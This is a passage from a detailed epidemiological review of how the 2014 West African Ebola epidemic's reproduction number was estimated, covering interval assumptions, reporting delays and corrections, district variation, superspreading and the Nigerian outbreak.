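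| Country | Pairs | Fitted mean and standard deviation (days) | R0 with the common interval | R0 with the country's own interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 40 | 19.0 and 11.2 | 1.73 | 1.95 |
| Liberia | 26 | 13.1 and 7.8 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Sierra Leone | 25 | 11.6 and 6.3 | 2.06 | 1.78 |

The values for the common interval differ slightly from the team's published estimates of 1.71, 1.83 and 2.02 because the team used the weekly counts rather than a single growth rate. With separate intervals, Guinea moves from the lowest R0 to the highest. The ranking of the countries therefore depends on whether the intervals really differed.

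The 7.4-day gap between Guinea and Sierra Leone is too large to attribute to chance if the pairs were independent and comparable. But it could reflect differences in how investigators traced contacts or how quickly they isolated patients, as well as differences in transmission. With only 25 to 40 pairs per country, using a common interval was defensible, but it hid a source of uncertainty.

The WHO team noted that their average interval was slightly longer than earlier estimates and offered two possible reasons. Contact tracing may have produced biased records of when people were exposed, in this outbreak or in earlier ones. Alternatively, responders may have isolated patients less effectively in West Africa, so more transmission happened late in the illness. If the second reason is correct, the interval depends partly on the response, and a value from one outbreak may not suit another.

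Later studies broadly support the WHO average. Nash and colleagues pooled six serial-interval estimates for Zaire virus from studies that met their quality threshold, and obtained a mean of 15.4 days, with a 95% interval of 13.2 to 17.5. However, factors other than sampling error accounted for 94% of the variation between the estimates. A pooling method that assumes a single true value for all studies gave 16.5 days, with an interval of 16.1 to 16.9. They considered this result probably too precise.

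They found 21 published estimates of the serial interval but only one of the generation interval, which the formula requires. Estimates of the two SEIR durations varied much more, from 0.1 to 31.2 days for the latent period and from 1.7 to 29.6 days for the infectious period. A modeller who took durations from the literature could therefore justify very different generation intervals.

### Why field data can make the interval too short

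Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, examined three ways contact data can distort estimates of the interval. They used values close to the WHO team's to calculate how far each would shift the estimate of R0 if the true value were 1.7.

Investigators usually start with a new patient and look back for the person who infected them, which makes the average interval between infections look too short while an epidemic is growing. If the epidemic doubles every 18 days, only half as many people caught the virus 18 days ago as today. Recently infected people therefore make up a disproportionate share of the possible sources, and investigators find too many short intervals. If the true mean were 15 days, the observed mean would be 12.6 days, and the estimated R0 would be 1.57 instead of 1.7, or 8 per cent too low.

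Following infected people forward would avoid this distortion, but if the data end while the epidemic is still growing, many of the people in the records will have caught the virus only recently. They have not yet infected everyone they will infect, so their longer intervals are missing from the data. A study with a fixed closing date can therefore underestimate the interval whichever way investigators trace the contacts, unless the analysis corrects for it.

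Using the serial interval in place of the generation interval can also distort estimates of R0. The two intervals have the same mean if incubation periods follow the same distribution in the people who transmit the virus and the people they infect. But the serial interval usually varies more, because it also depends on the difference between the two patients' incubation periods. Britton and Scalia Tomba found that the estimate of R0 would be 1.8 per cent too low if the serial interval's relative spread were 20 per cent larger than the generation interval's, and 9.6 per cent too low if it were twice as large.

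Britton and Scalia Tomba expected almost no error from this source for Ebola, because people become infectious at about the time their symptoms start. The WHO team had assumed that the two times coincide exactly. When Britton and Scalia Tomba let them differ by up to 20 per cent of the latent period, R0 changed by only 0.2 per cent. This result depends on their assumption that a person's incubation period is unrelated to how long the person is infectious afterwards.

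In *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) concluded instead that serial intervals give the correct reproduction number if investigators measure them forward from the first symptoms of the person who transmits the virus. If so, the direction of measurement matters more than whether the interval starts at symptoms or infection.

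Britton and Scalia Tomba calculated that the largest distortion came from restricting the data to patients with a single possible source, as the WHO team did for their 92 pairs. This restriction tends to remove long incubation periods, because someone who takes longer to fall ill has more time to meet a second Ebola patient. They estimated that it would shorten the apparent mean incubation period from 11.4 to 8.1 days and the apparent mean generation interval from 15.3 to 12.0 days. The estimate of R0 would then be 1.50, which is 12 per cent too low.

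For that calculation, they had to guess how often contact leads to infection, and chose one in two. The WHO team's data suggest an effect much smaller than 3.3 days. The fitted mean incubation period was 9.1 days for patients exposed on a single day and 9.7 days for patients exposed on several days.

Together, the three distortions would make R0 about 20 per cent too low. If they had fully affected the WHO team's estimate for Liberia, correcting them would raise it from 1.83 to about 2.3. But Britton and Scalia Tomba treated the WHO interval as the true one and calculated how biased sampling would change it, so they did not show that the published interval was itself too short by that much. They also showed that investigators could keep patients with several possible sources of infection in the analysis by using a statistical model that gives each exposure a probability of having caused the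 infection.

*Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* (2026) models populations in which each person has a limited set of contacts, rather than mixing uniformly. In this model, the time at which a patient first infects a given contact is shorter, on average, than the time at which the patient could infect that contact, because a contact who catches the virus early can't catch it again later. The same could happen in a household where one patient exposes the same few relatives every day, although the effect on the West African estimates is unknown.

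### Comparing intervals and R0 across studies

In their review, Wong and colleagues found no significant correlation between R0 and the serial interval, the incubation period or the infectious period, either overall or within individual countries. They used a rank correlation, which tests whether studies with higher values of one quantity tend to have higher values of another. A positive correlation might be expected if the assumed interval has such a strong effect on R0.

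This is consistent with the formula, which describes the effect of changing the interval at a fixed growth rate. The studies in the review covered different countries and dates, so their growth rates differed too. The middle half of their serial intervals ran from 12.28 to 16.35 days. At Liberia's growth rate, and with the same relative spread as the WHO interval, that range would move R0 from 1.79 to 2.12. With the interval held fixed, the growth rates implied by the WHO team's doubling times for the three countries move R0 by the same amount, from 1.73 to 2.06. Differences in growth rate could therefore easily hide the effect of the interval.

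Modellers also adjusted other quantities when fitting their models. In a model where control measures gradually reduce transmission, a high R0 followed by a rapid decline can produce about the same number of cases as a lower R0 with a slower decline. Althaus's estimate for Sierra Leone combined a short interval with a high R0, the opposite of the expected pattern. A few such estimates would weaken any correlation between the interval and R0 across studies.

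The test also had limited power. Wong and colleagues could include only studies that reported both R0 and the relevant duration, and some of those studies took the duration from the same earlier papers. With 15 studies, for example, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant. Dividing the studies by country made the groups even smaller.

Comparing the studies mainly shows that they differed in more than the interval. Changing the interval within a single study tests its effect more directly, because the case data stay the same. Chowell and colleagues did this for the Congo outbreak, and R0 varied widely. Fisman and colleagues also varied the interval, running their West African model with generation times of 12 and 18 days.

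### Including the interval's uncertainty in R0

If a study treats the interval between infections as known, its range for R0 reflects only the uncertainty in the case data. For Liberia, Chowell and Nishiura's 95% interval for the growth rate was 0.051 to 0.055 a day, which gives an R0 between 1.99 and 2.08 when the WHO estimate of the interval between infections is held fixed. If the growth rate is fixed at 0.053 and the mean serial interval varies across Nash and colleagues' pooled range of 13.2 to 17.5 days, R0 runs from 1.86 to 2.22. This range is about four times as wide, even before allowing for any bias in the contact data.

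Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, developed a method that separates each R0 estimate into the growth rate, the mean generation interval and the relative spread of that interval. The method gives each of the three a probability distribution and combines them into a distribution for R0. They applied it to early estimates for the virus that causes COVID-19 and showed that leaving out the uncertainty in any of the three could make a study's reported range for R0 too narrow.

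The same approach would work for Ebola, but many modellers have kept using a single fixed interval. Krauer, Gsteiger and colleagues (2016), in *Heterogeneity in District-Level Transmission of Ebola Virus Disease during the 2013-2015 Epidemic*, converted growth rates from 53 districts into R0 with a gamma distribution fitted to the WHO interval. They left out the uncertainty in that distribution for simplicity, so their ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the growth rates. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number*, published in 2025, also uses a fixed interval, with a mean of 15.3 days and a standard deviation of 9.3 days, in all its analyses of Ebola data.

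## What the case counts recorded and missed

Estimating R0 requires a growth rate, r, and an interval between infections. Modellers took r from case counts, which rise when more people fall ill, but also when health workers find a larger share of the sick, laboratories work faster, or data managers add old records. A modeller who attributes the whole rise to transmission will overestimate R0, even with the right interval and formula.

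### From symptoms to the official total

Health teams in Sierra Leone learned of patients when a relative or village chief called for help, a contact tracer noticed symptoms, or the patient walked into a clinic. According to *Epidemiological Data Management during an Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease* (Owada, Eckmanns and colleagues, 2016), a surveillance officer was then supposed to fill in a form with the patient's details, symptoms and the date symptoms began. One copy was to go to the laboratory with the blood sample, and another to the district's Ebola response centre, where data managers would enter it into a database.

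Forms arrived late or incomplete, and the database was never up to date. Staff entered laboratory results and forms separately, so some patients appeared twice. Duplicates were hard to find because many people shared names and spellings varied. *Frequency and spelling of names in the Sierra Leone Ebola Database* gives the example of "Fatou" and "Fatu". WHO and the health ministry therefore built their situation reports on laboratory results, which came sooner. These reports could easily omit someone who died at home without a test.

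In Liberia, county officers reported mainly by telephone, and ministry staff compiled the national total by hand. *Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease from Exotic Infection to Global Health Priority* (Arwady, Bawo and colleagues, 2015) describes a CDC team's work there in July and August 2014. In the worst discrepancy the team saw, the national report listed 4 cases for a county whose health team knew of more than 80. The county's surveillance officer had died and its public hospital had closed.

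Until late August, Liberia had one laboratory that could test for Ebola. It handled 30 to 40 samples a day and was a full day's drive from many outlying areas. By 15 August the ministry had counted 826 cases, of which only 23.5 per cent had a positive test. A modeller who used confirmed cases alone would have had a series about a quarter as large. Its growth would also have flattened once the laboratory reached its limit, even if the epidemic kept growing.

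Suspected case counts avoid that limit but include people with other diseases. Malaria has early symptoms similar to Ebola's, and before the epidemic it accounted for about 38 per cent of hospital admissions in Sierra Leone, according to Owada and colleagues.

### Delays between illness and report

In *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, the WHO Ebola Response Team found from its patient records that WHO was notified of a case an average of 6.1 days after the patient's first symptoms. The average was 7.5 days in Guinea, 6.0 in Liberia and 4.5 in Sierra Leone. The standard deviation was 8.5 days, so some patients entered the records several weeks after falling ill.

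Much of the delay came before patients reached care. The average time from first symptoms to hospital was 5.0 days. In one Sierra Leonean district, the median time from first symptoms to an alert was 4 days, according to *The Ebola virus disease outbreak in Tonkolili district, Sierra Leone*. Usually, health workers then took a sample the same day and the laboratory tested it a day later, although the slowest test took 20 days.

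Delays were far longer in remote places. *Rapid Response to Ebola Outbreaks in Remote Areas* covers 12 outbreaks in Liberian communities. The investigation began 36 days after the first patient fell ill in Small Ganta, which had 64 cases, and 58 days after in Jenewonde, which had 35. When investigators arrive that late, several weeks of cases can enter the count almost at once.

Reporting delays do not change the estimated growth rate if cases grow steadily and the pattern of delays stays the same, because the reported curve is then the true curve moved a few days later. If reporting speeds up, the estimate is too high. For example, if the average delay falls from 7.5 to 4.5 days over a month, the reports from those 30 days cover 33 days of illness, and growth looks 10 per cent too fast. Liberia's growth rate of 0.053 a day would then appear as 0.058, which would raise the estimate of R0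 from 2.03 to 2.16 with the WHO team's serial interval.

Uneven delays also blur any change in transmission. If transmission drops sharply one week, reports keep adding patients who fell ill earlier for weeks, so the drop looks later and more gradual than it was. Sorting patients by the date of their first symptoms solves this problem, but the latest counts are then too low because many people who recently fell ill are not yet in the records. The WHO team had data up to 14 September 2014 but could estimate Rt reliably only up to early September.

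*Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* used WHO's patient database, published on 11 January 2015, for older weeks and the situation reports for recent ones. The situation reports became more complete than the database on different dates in different districts, from 30 November 2014 to 4 January 2015.

### Why running totals sometimes fell

The official running totals sometimes fell because they included suspected cases, and health ministries removed people who turned out not to have Ebola. WHO reported 13,703 cases on 29 October 2014. Two days later, WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2014) gave a total of 13,567, mainly because Guinea had discarded suspected cases. Corrections outnumbered new cases in the following week, for which ECDC's *Epidemiological update* (2014) records a figure of minus 299 for the region and minus 476 for Sierra Leone.

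Corrections also raised the case counts. WHO's total rose from 8,997 in its report of 15 October to 13,703 about two weeks later, an increase of 52 per cent. A fuller check of the patient databases had added 3,792 cases, which ECDC noted had occurred throughout the epidemic. Without them, the total would have risen by only about 10 per cent. WHO's assistant director-general Bruce Aylward attributed the jump to earlier under-reporting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reported Ebola cases jump to 13,703, WHO reports* (2014).

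The R0 estimates published in August and September came before this revision, so their data probably lacked many of the added cases. The effect on the estimates depends on when those patients fell ill. If the missing cases were spread over time in proportion to the reported ones, leaving them out did not change the estimated growth rate.

WHO left some figures out of its report of 24 December 2014 because so many probable and suspected cases were being reclassified. In the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another species that causes Ebola disease, WHO cut its count of suspected cases from 906 to 116 after tests ruled many of them out (Dawn, *WHO reports sharp drop in suspected Ebola cases from 906 to 116*). By August, WHO (2026) was reporting only confirmed and probable cases.

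### Constant and changing under-reporting

If health workers report 40 per cent of cases and true cases rise from 100 to 200 a day in 13 days, reported cases rise from 40 to 80 a day. Both series double in the same time, so they have the same growth rate and give the same R0. Missing cases therefore does not bias the estimate as long as the share missed stays constant.

Suppose the reported share grows to 46.5 per cent over those 13 days. Reported cases rise from 40 to 93, and the doubling time appears to be 10.7 days. In general, if true cases grow exponentially at rate r and the reported share grows exponentially at rate k, reported cases grow at rate r + k.

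If the share of cases reported doubles over 60 days, k is 0.693 / 60, or 0.0116 a day. This would raise Liberia's apparent growth rate from 0.053 to 0.065 a day. With the serial interval from Uganda, R0 would rise from about 1.8 to about 2.1, and the share of transmission that must be prevented to stop the epidemic growing would rise from 45 to 52 per cent. Replacing the Uganda interval with the WHO one has about as large an effect.

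Estimates can also be too low if the share of cases reported falls. If that share halved over 60 days, a true growth rate of 0.053 per day would appear as 0.041, and R0 as about 1.6. In Liberia, the share could have moved in either direction in mid-2014. The ministry set up telephone hotlines and improved its surveillance, which would have raised it, but treatment units turned patients away and the laboratory could not keep up, which would have lowered it. In mid-October, WHO still saw a mismatch between the relatively low numbers of new cases in Liberia's official system and other reports. It is therefore uncertain whether the early Liberian estimates were too high or too low.

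Even constant under-reporting can lower the growth rate estimated by a model that fixes both the date and the number of the first cases. If such a model starts with one case and has to match the reported total 100 days later, halving that total lowers the estimated growth rate by about 0.007 a day. A modeller can avoid this by estimating the starting date or number instead of fixing both.

In the review by Wong and colleagues, the median R0 was 1.90 for models that allowed for under-reporting and 1.71 for models that did not, and the difference was not significant. This would be expected if most modellers multiplied every count by the same factor, because doing so raises the number of cases, which matters for a forecast, but does not change the growth rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much changes in the share of cases reported distorted estimates of R0.

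### How reporting varied by place and time

Estimates of the share of cases that were reported differ widely. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* (Dalziel, Lau and colleagues, 2018) cites three earlier ones. A study in Montserrado, Liberia, put the share at 33 per cent by comparing overlapping lists of patients. The CDC's first estimate was 40 per cent, and a study of virus genomes gave 83 per cent. Each is a single figure, so none can show whether the share changed over time.

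Dalziel and colleagues used burials to track the share of cases reported each week. Sierra Leone's law required a safe burial for everyone who died outside hospital, and burial teams were supposed to take a skin swab from each body. The Red Cross had records of 6,491 burials in four districts between October 2014 and April 2015. It had test results for 4,020 of them, and 386 were positive.

Some people who died at home were not tested for Ebola, and others did not have a safe burial. To estimate how many of them had Ebola, Dalziel and colleagues first calculated the expected number of deaths outside hospital, using a household survey from the capital that implied 8.22 deaths at home per 1,000 people a year. They then assumed that Ebola was as common among the untested dead as among the tested, which gave them the number of unreported Ebola deaths. They converted these deaths into unreported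 cases by assuming that half of the people with unreported Ebola died.

On 20 October 2014, the estimated share was 68 per cent in the capital district, Western Area Urban, 55 per cent in neighbouring Western Area Rural, 33 per cent in Bo and 27 per cent in Bombali. By early January it had reached 96 per cent in the capital district but had hardly changed in Bo and Bombali. By 30 March it was about 83 per cent or higher in all four districts.

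These figures imply that the share in Bombali grew by about 1.3% a day between early January and the end of March. That is slightly faster than doubling every 60 days, so an error as large as the one in the Liberian example is realistic. When Dalziel and colleagues corrected the counts, Rt changed significantly in Bo and Bombali, especially early in the series, but not in the two districts around the capital.

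The level of reporting is less certain than its trend. Dalziel and colleagues tried fatality rates from 25 to 90 per cent, which gave wide intervals, and they had to assume that people died at home at the same rate in every district. They argue that differences in ordinary mortality would have to be implausibly large to explain why the share of cases reported more than doubled outside the capital. But the burial records begin in October 2014, after the earliest R0 estimates appeared, so they do not cover changes in reporting during the spring and summer.

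### Sierra Leone's two phases

The period a modeller chooses can matter more than any of these corrections. Chowell and Nishiura split Sierra Leone's curve at 8 July 2014 and fitted a doubling time of about 8 days before that date and 33 days afterwards. The corrected R0 was 2.56 for the first phase, which means responders would have to prevent 61 per cent of transmission to stop cases growing. For the second phase it was 1.28, which lowers the requirement to 22 per cent.

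The WHO team split its patient records at almost the same date. The table compares its results with those of Chowell and Nishiura and with *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number of the 2014 West Africa* outbreak, a study of growth from July onward. The growth rates for the patient records are calculated from the team's doubling times.

| Study and data | Period in 2014 | Growth rate per day | Reproduction number |
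|---|---|---|---|
| Chowell and Nishiura, running totals | up to 8 July | 0.085 | 2.56 (recalculated) |
| *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, patient records | up to 6 July | 0.054 | 2.02 |
| Chowell and Nishiura, running totals | after 8 July | 0.021 | 1.28 (recalculated) |
| *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, patient records | 21 July to 31 August | 0.023 | 1.38 |
| *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number of the 2014 West Africa* outbreak, new cases | 1 July to 8 September | 0.015 | – |

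All three studies show slow growth after early July, but the two estimates for the early phase differ widely. The interval between infections can't explain this difference, because fitting a growth rate to running totals doesn't use it. The interval does affect the R0 calculated from that rate. With the Uganda interval, a growth rate of 0.054 gives an R0 of about 1.85 instead of 2.56. The WHO team sorted patients by the date of their first symptoms and used records that staff had until September to complete. Some of the steep early rise in the running totals may therefore come from reporting.

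Catch-up reporting is a plausible cause. Laboratories confirmed Sierra Leone's first case on 25 May, but *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a later review, describes an earlier, undetected "slow and silent" phase. A woman who had travelled from Guinea to Sierra Leone died of Ebola in January. Once health workers started looking, they would have found a growing share of cases. That share would have had to rise about fourfold between 25 May and 8 July to explain the whole gap between 0.054 and 0.085.

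Chowell and Nishiura suggested instead that the early phase might reflect clusters of cases in hospitals. Such clusters did occur. *Understanding the Emergence of Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone* describes a nurse who fell ill after treating patients in Koindu and died at a health centre in Daru on 24 May. Three of the health workers who treated her there also died. But according to *Successful Control of Ebola Virus Disease*, health workers made up only 4 per cent of confirmed patients admitted to the Kailahun treatment centre in June and July. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the figure omits patients who caught the virus in hospital and doesn't cover Kenema.

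A funeral probably mattered more. Investigators traced the first cases to the burial of a traditional healer who had been in contact with patients from Guinea, and they eventually linked 365 deaths to it. In June and July, 33 per cent of the patients admitted in Kailahun reported contact with a funeral, compared with 16 per cent from August to December. These infections were real, but when one event infects many people at once, cases jump, and a growth rate fitted across the jump is a poor measure of how many people a typical patient infects. *Ebola Transmission Linked to a Single Traditional Funeral Ceremony* (Victory, Coronado and colleagues, 2015) reports such a jump in Kissidougou, Guinea, where the weekly count rose from 1 to 62 in December 2014 after another funeral.

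The slowdown after early July was at least partly real. Kailahun had 388 cases in June and July but 264 in the next five months. The share of admitted patients who arrived within three days of their first symptoms rose from 19 to 37 per cent, so they had less time to infect others at home. Better access to care should also have raised the share of cases that were reported, so changes in reporting alone are unlikely to explain the decline there.

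Transmission was probably fast in June, largely because of one funeral, and catch-up reporting probably made it look even faster. The early phase fits the definition of R0 best because control measures had barely begun, but it also has the fewest cases and the least reliable counts.

### The choice of period elsewhere

For Guinea, the WHO team based its R0 of 1.71 on patients who fell ill up to 30 March, a week after the country notified WHO of the outbreak. Rt fluctuated around 1 from March to July, then rose to an average of 1.81 between 21 July and 31 August, slightly above the estimated R0. A model that fits one transmission rate to the whole period averages the months when Rt was near 1 with the periods of faster spread. This may help explain why Wong and colleagues' review found a lower median estimate for Guinea than for Liberia or Sierra Leone.

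The choice of period does not always change the estimate of R0. In *Heterogeneity in District-Level Transmission of Ebola Virus Disease*, Krauer and colleagues varied the length of the exponential phase in their district data and found no substantial effect. Their model estimated all the districts together, which makes the estimates for districts with few cases more stable.

Valeri, Patterson-Lomba and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Subnational Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic Dynamics from Sociodemographic Indicators*, compared growth over the first 6 and the first 15 weeks in 35 regions. Growth over 15 weeks correlated strongly with the final size of a region's epidemic, but growth over 6 weeks did not. WHO published regional totals at irregular intervals, so the researchers filled gaps of more than a week by drawing a straight line between two totals. This makes new cases look constant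 during the gap, hiding any rise or fall.

### Patient records and virus genomes

Individual patient records solve some of the problems of published totals, because they contain dates of first symptoms and analysts can remove duplicates and exclude suspected cases. But they mainly cover people who reached a hospital, so a rise in the number of beds can look like a rise in infections. They also have gaps, and the WHO team could calculate the delay from symptoms to notification for only 2,185 of its 4,010 patients. Sierra Leone's health ministry and the CDC later merged the available records into a more complete database, as *Quality of age data in the Sierra Leone Ebola database* explains, but this was too late for the early estimates.

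Researchers can estimate R0 from virus genomes without a full count of cases. The virus mutates as it spreads, so they can compare samples from different patients and reconstruct a family tree of the infections. In a fast-growing epidemic, the branches of the tree split in quick succession. A statistical model can estimate the epidemic's growth rate from the timing of the splits, then use that rate and the duration of infection to estimate R0.

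In *Insights into the Early Epidemic Spread of Ebola in Sierra Leone* (2014), Stadler, Kühnert and colleagues applied this method to genomes from 72 patients sampled between late May and mid-June. They left out six patients whose viruses came from a separate introduction. The simplest model gave a median R0 of 1.65 (95% interval 1.02 to 2.70). The model they considered most plausible included an incubation period and gave a median of 2.18 (1.24 to 3.55). Their other main models gave medians between these two.

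They found no sign that transmission had slowed by mid-June, which fits a turning point in early July. The 72 viruses had a common ancestor in about mid-May, so the patients did not belong to chains that had spread undetected in Sierra Leone since January. This limits how much such chains could have contributed to the June surge. Health workers could still have found a growing share of the newer cases. The interval for R0 contains both the WHO team's 2.02 and the 2.56 from the running totals, so it is too wide to distinguish between them.

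Genomic estimates also depend on assumptions about time. Stadler and colleagues obtained a median R0 of 2.18 when they fixed the incubation period at 5.6 days, and 1.85 when they fixed it at 2.3 days. The method of building the tree also affected the estimates. A simpler analysis, which used trees from an earlier study instead of estimating the tree and R0 together, gave medians of 1.24 to 1.45.

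Changing coverage is a problem for this method too, because Stadler and colleagues assumed that the share of infected people included in the sample was zero before the first sample and constant afterwards. In their simplest model, they estimated this share at 65 per cent, with an interval of 20 to 100 per cent, so the genomes contained little information about how many infections health workers had missed.

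## Differences between places and the part played by chance

Studies that covered different countries, districts or periods could produce different estimates of R0 even with complete case counts and the correct interval between infections. The virus may have spread faster in one place than in another, or a few early patients may have happened to infect unusually many people.

### Estimates for 53 districts

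Krauer and colleagues estimated R0 for 53 of the 56 districts that had cases, using weekly counts of confirmed and probable cases from WHO's patient database. They treated a local outbreak, or wave, as over once a district had gone 42 days without a new case, twice the maximum incubation period. In each district they took the first wave with cases in at least three different weeks and fitted exponential growth to its first eight weeks. They chose eight weeks to even out some of the early randomness but end the fitting period before control measures took effect. Only 9 per cent of the districts had a working Ebola treatment unit by then.

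The model gave each country an average growth rate and let the rates of its districts vary around it. The estimate for a district with few cases therefore relied partly on data from the rest of the country, which pulled the estimate towards the country's average.

| Country | Districts | Median district R0 | Lowest and highest | Share of districts below 1 | National R0 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
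| Guinea | 25 | 0.91 | 0.36 (Dubréka) and 1.72 (Beyla) | 56% | 0.97 (0.77–1.18) |
| Liberia | 15 | 1.68 | 0.53 (Maryland) and 3.37 (Margibi) | 33% | 1.26 (0.98–1.55) |
| Sierra Leone | 13 | 1.50 | 1.14 (Koinadugu) and 2.73 (Western Rural) | 0% | 1.66 (1.32–2.00) |

An R0 below 1 here means that weekly cases tended to fall during the first eight weeks. In Margibi, by contrast, responders would have had to prevent 70 per cent of transmission to stop the outbreak growing.

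Krauer and colleagues then looked for district features associated with a higher R0. The clearest was greater wealth, measured by household possessions (p = 0.017). Population density had a weaker association (p = 0.086), and R0 was about 0.08 higher for each doubling of density. They found no clear link with the number of people per sleeping room or the walking time to water. Because wealthier districts were also more densely populated, the team interpreted both associations as effects of urban life, where people have more contacts.

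The evidence for this is modest, because none of the four tests reached the p-value below 0.0125 that a common correction for multiple testing would require. The result also applies to districts rather than people. Krauer and colleagues cite a study of individual patients in which those from poorer communities infected more people than those from wealthy ones. The two findings are compatible if the poorer communities were crowded parts of the wealthier, urban districts.

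### What a national figure averages

A country's case curve is the sum of local outbreaks that start and stop at different times. *Introduction of Ebola virus into a remote border district of Sierra Leone* (DeSilva, Styles and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first evidence of Ebola in the remote district of Koinadugu was a cluster of deaths in early October 2014. By then, the outbreak in Kailahun, another district, was long past its peak.

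Santermans, Robesyn and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level*, estimated weekly growth in all the affected districts and found that it varied widely between districts and changed quickly. They also fitted separate SEIR models to four districts, including the capitals Conakry and Freetown, and let the reproduction number (Rt) change every 21 days. Rt ranged from near 0 to 3.5. They could not use this model everywhere because case numbers in some districts followed no consistent pattern.

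If weekly cases rise from 80 to 120 in one district and fall from 20 to 10 in another, the national count rises by 30 per cent, from 100 to 130, although neither district's cases grew at that rate. The unweighted average of the two districts' changes is zero, because cases rose by half in one and fell by half in the other. A national curve gives most weight to the districts with the most cases, which are often those where the virus has spread fastest.

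This helps explain why Krauer and colleagues' national estimates for Guinea and Liberia were lower than every published estimate in their comparison. Their estimate for Sierra Leone fell within the published range. They averaged the growth of local outbreaks, each timed from its own start, while other modellers fitted the national curve. Their approach is useful for estimating how fast a typical new local outbreak will grow. The national curve is more useful for predicting how many beds a country will need.

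Most transmission stayed local, but the few infected people who moved between districts had a large effect. Backer and Wallinga (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of the 2014 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, estimated that 4 to 10 per cent of newly infected people moved to another district. *Phylodynamic Analysis of Ebola Virus Disease Transmission in Sierra Leone*, a study of virus genomes, identified six districts that did much to spread the virus to others and four that received it without passing it on. An average that counts all these districts equally gives little weight to the ones that kept the epidemic going.

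### Superspreading

R0 is an average, and few Ebola patients infected close to the average number of people. Faye, Boëlle and colleagues (2015) provide the best evidence in *Chains of transmission and control of Ebola virus disease in Conakry, Guinea*. They interviewed patients, families and neighbours in Conakry and two other areas, and worked out who had infected whom for 152 of the 193 cases reported between February and August 2014.

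Althaus (2015), in *Ebola superspreading*, counted how many people each of the 152 patients had infected. Together they infected 145 people, but 72 per cent of the patients infected nobody. One infected 17 people and another 14. The six who infected the most people were 4 per cent of the patients and caused 46 per cent of the infections.

Epidemiologists describe this inequality with the dispersion parameter, k. They usually assume that the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is R0 + R0²/k, as *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* sets out. A smaller k means greater inequality. If k is very large, all patients are equally likely to infect others, and the numbers they infect differ only by chance. A k of 1 corresponds to the standard SEIR model, in which patients differ only in how long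 they remain infectious. If k is below 1, they also differ in how many contacts they have or how likely each contact is to lead to infection.

Althaus estimated k at 0.18, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.26. Other studies of the epidemic also found values well below 1. *Determinants of Transmission Risk*, which covers the late stage of the epidemic in Guinea, gives 0.31 and reports that 7.2 per cent of cases caused 53.5 per cent of the observed infections. *A mechanistic spatio-temporal framework for modelling individual-to-individual transmission* reconstructed transmission chains statistically and obtained 0.47, or 0.37 using an earlier study's method. *Spatial and temporal dynamics of superspreading events* attributes about 61 per cent of infections to superspreaders, and *Sudan virus disease super-spreading, Uganda, 2022* gives their share of cases as 3 per cent.

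The full range of published values is much wider. Nash and colleagues found 14 estimates of k, 12 of them for West Africa, ranging from 0.02 to 2.2. Estimating k is difficult partly because a patient can appear to have infected nobody when investigators stopped tracing or missed a link. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving out the last cases in each chain raised estimates of k about tenfold, and Ebola no longer showed superspreading. This correction is extreme because many of those last patients really did infect nobody, but it suggests that incomplete tracing can make k look too small.

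The chains are less useful for estimating R0. Althaus obtained an average of 0.95 infections per case, which is 145 infections divided by 152 cases. The other seven patients caught the virus from someone outside the recorded chains. Any complete set of chains that has ended must give an average below 1, because every chain contains at least one patient infected from outside it. Faye and colleagues' figure for March 2014, before infection control improved, is closer to R0. That month, patients who were not health workers infected an average of 2.3 people (1.6 to 3.2), although this figure is based on only about 20 infections.

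### How much ten cases can show

Even if R0 is 2 and investigators know exactly how many people each of the first ten cases infected, the average of those ten numbers can be far from 2. The table gives the probabilities for three values of k, calculated from the negative binomial distribution.

| k | One case infects nobody | Average of ten cases is below 1 | Average of ten cases is 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
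| Very large (equal infectiousness) | 14% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 (standard SEIR model) | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.18 (Althaus's estimate) | 64% | 28% | 11% |

With a true R0 of 2 and a k of 0.18, the number of people infected by a single case has a variance of 2 + 4/0.18, or 24.2, and a standard deviation of 4.9. Averaging over ten cases reduces the standard deviation to 1.6. More than a quarter of such groups would give an estimate below 1, which would mean the outbreak was already dying out, and about one in nine would give an estimate of at least 4, although the true R0 is the same for all of them.

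Chance matters much less in larger groups of cases. The standard deviation of the average number of people infected by each case is 0.49 for 100 cases and 0.16 for 1,000. Chance could therefore produce large differences between districts or between estimates from the first few weeks, but it affected national estimates based on many hundreds of cases much less.

### The outbreak in Nigeria

The Nigerian estimate of about 9 came from an outbreak that began with one traveller, a diplomat who had cared for his sister in Liberia before she died of Ebola on 8 July 2014. He flew to Lagos on 20 July, became ill on the way and collapsed at the airport. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* (Fasina, Shittu and colleagues, 2014) reports that the diagnosis took about three days and that he died in a private hospital on 25 July. He had infected 12 people, nine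 of them health workers who caught the virus before anyone knew he had Ebola.

The authorities opened an emergency centre on 23 July. Contact tracers eventually identified 898 contacts and isolated those who fell ill, but one infected contact evaded them and flew to the southern city of Port Harcourt. A doctor there treated this patient, caught the virus and infected two more people before dying on 22 August. The traveller infected 12 people, who infected five others, who infected two more. Cases after the first therefore infected an average of about 0.4 people each. Nigeria reported no new cases after 5 September, and WHO declared the outbreak over on 20 October, after 20 cases and eight deaths.

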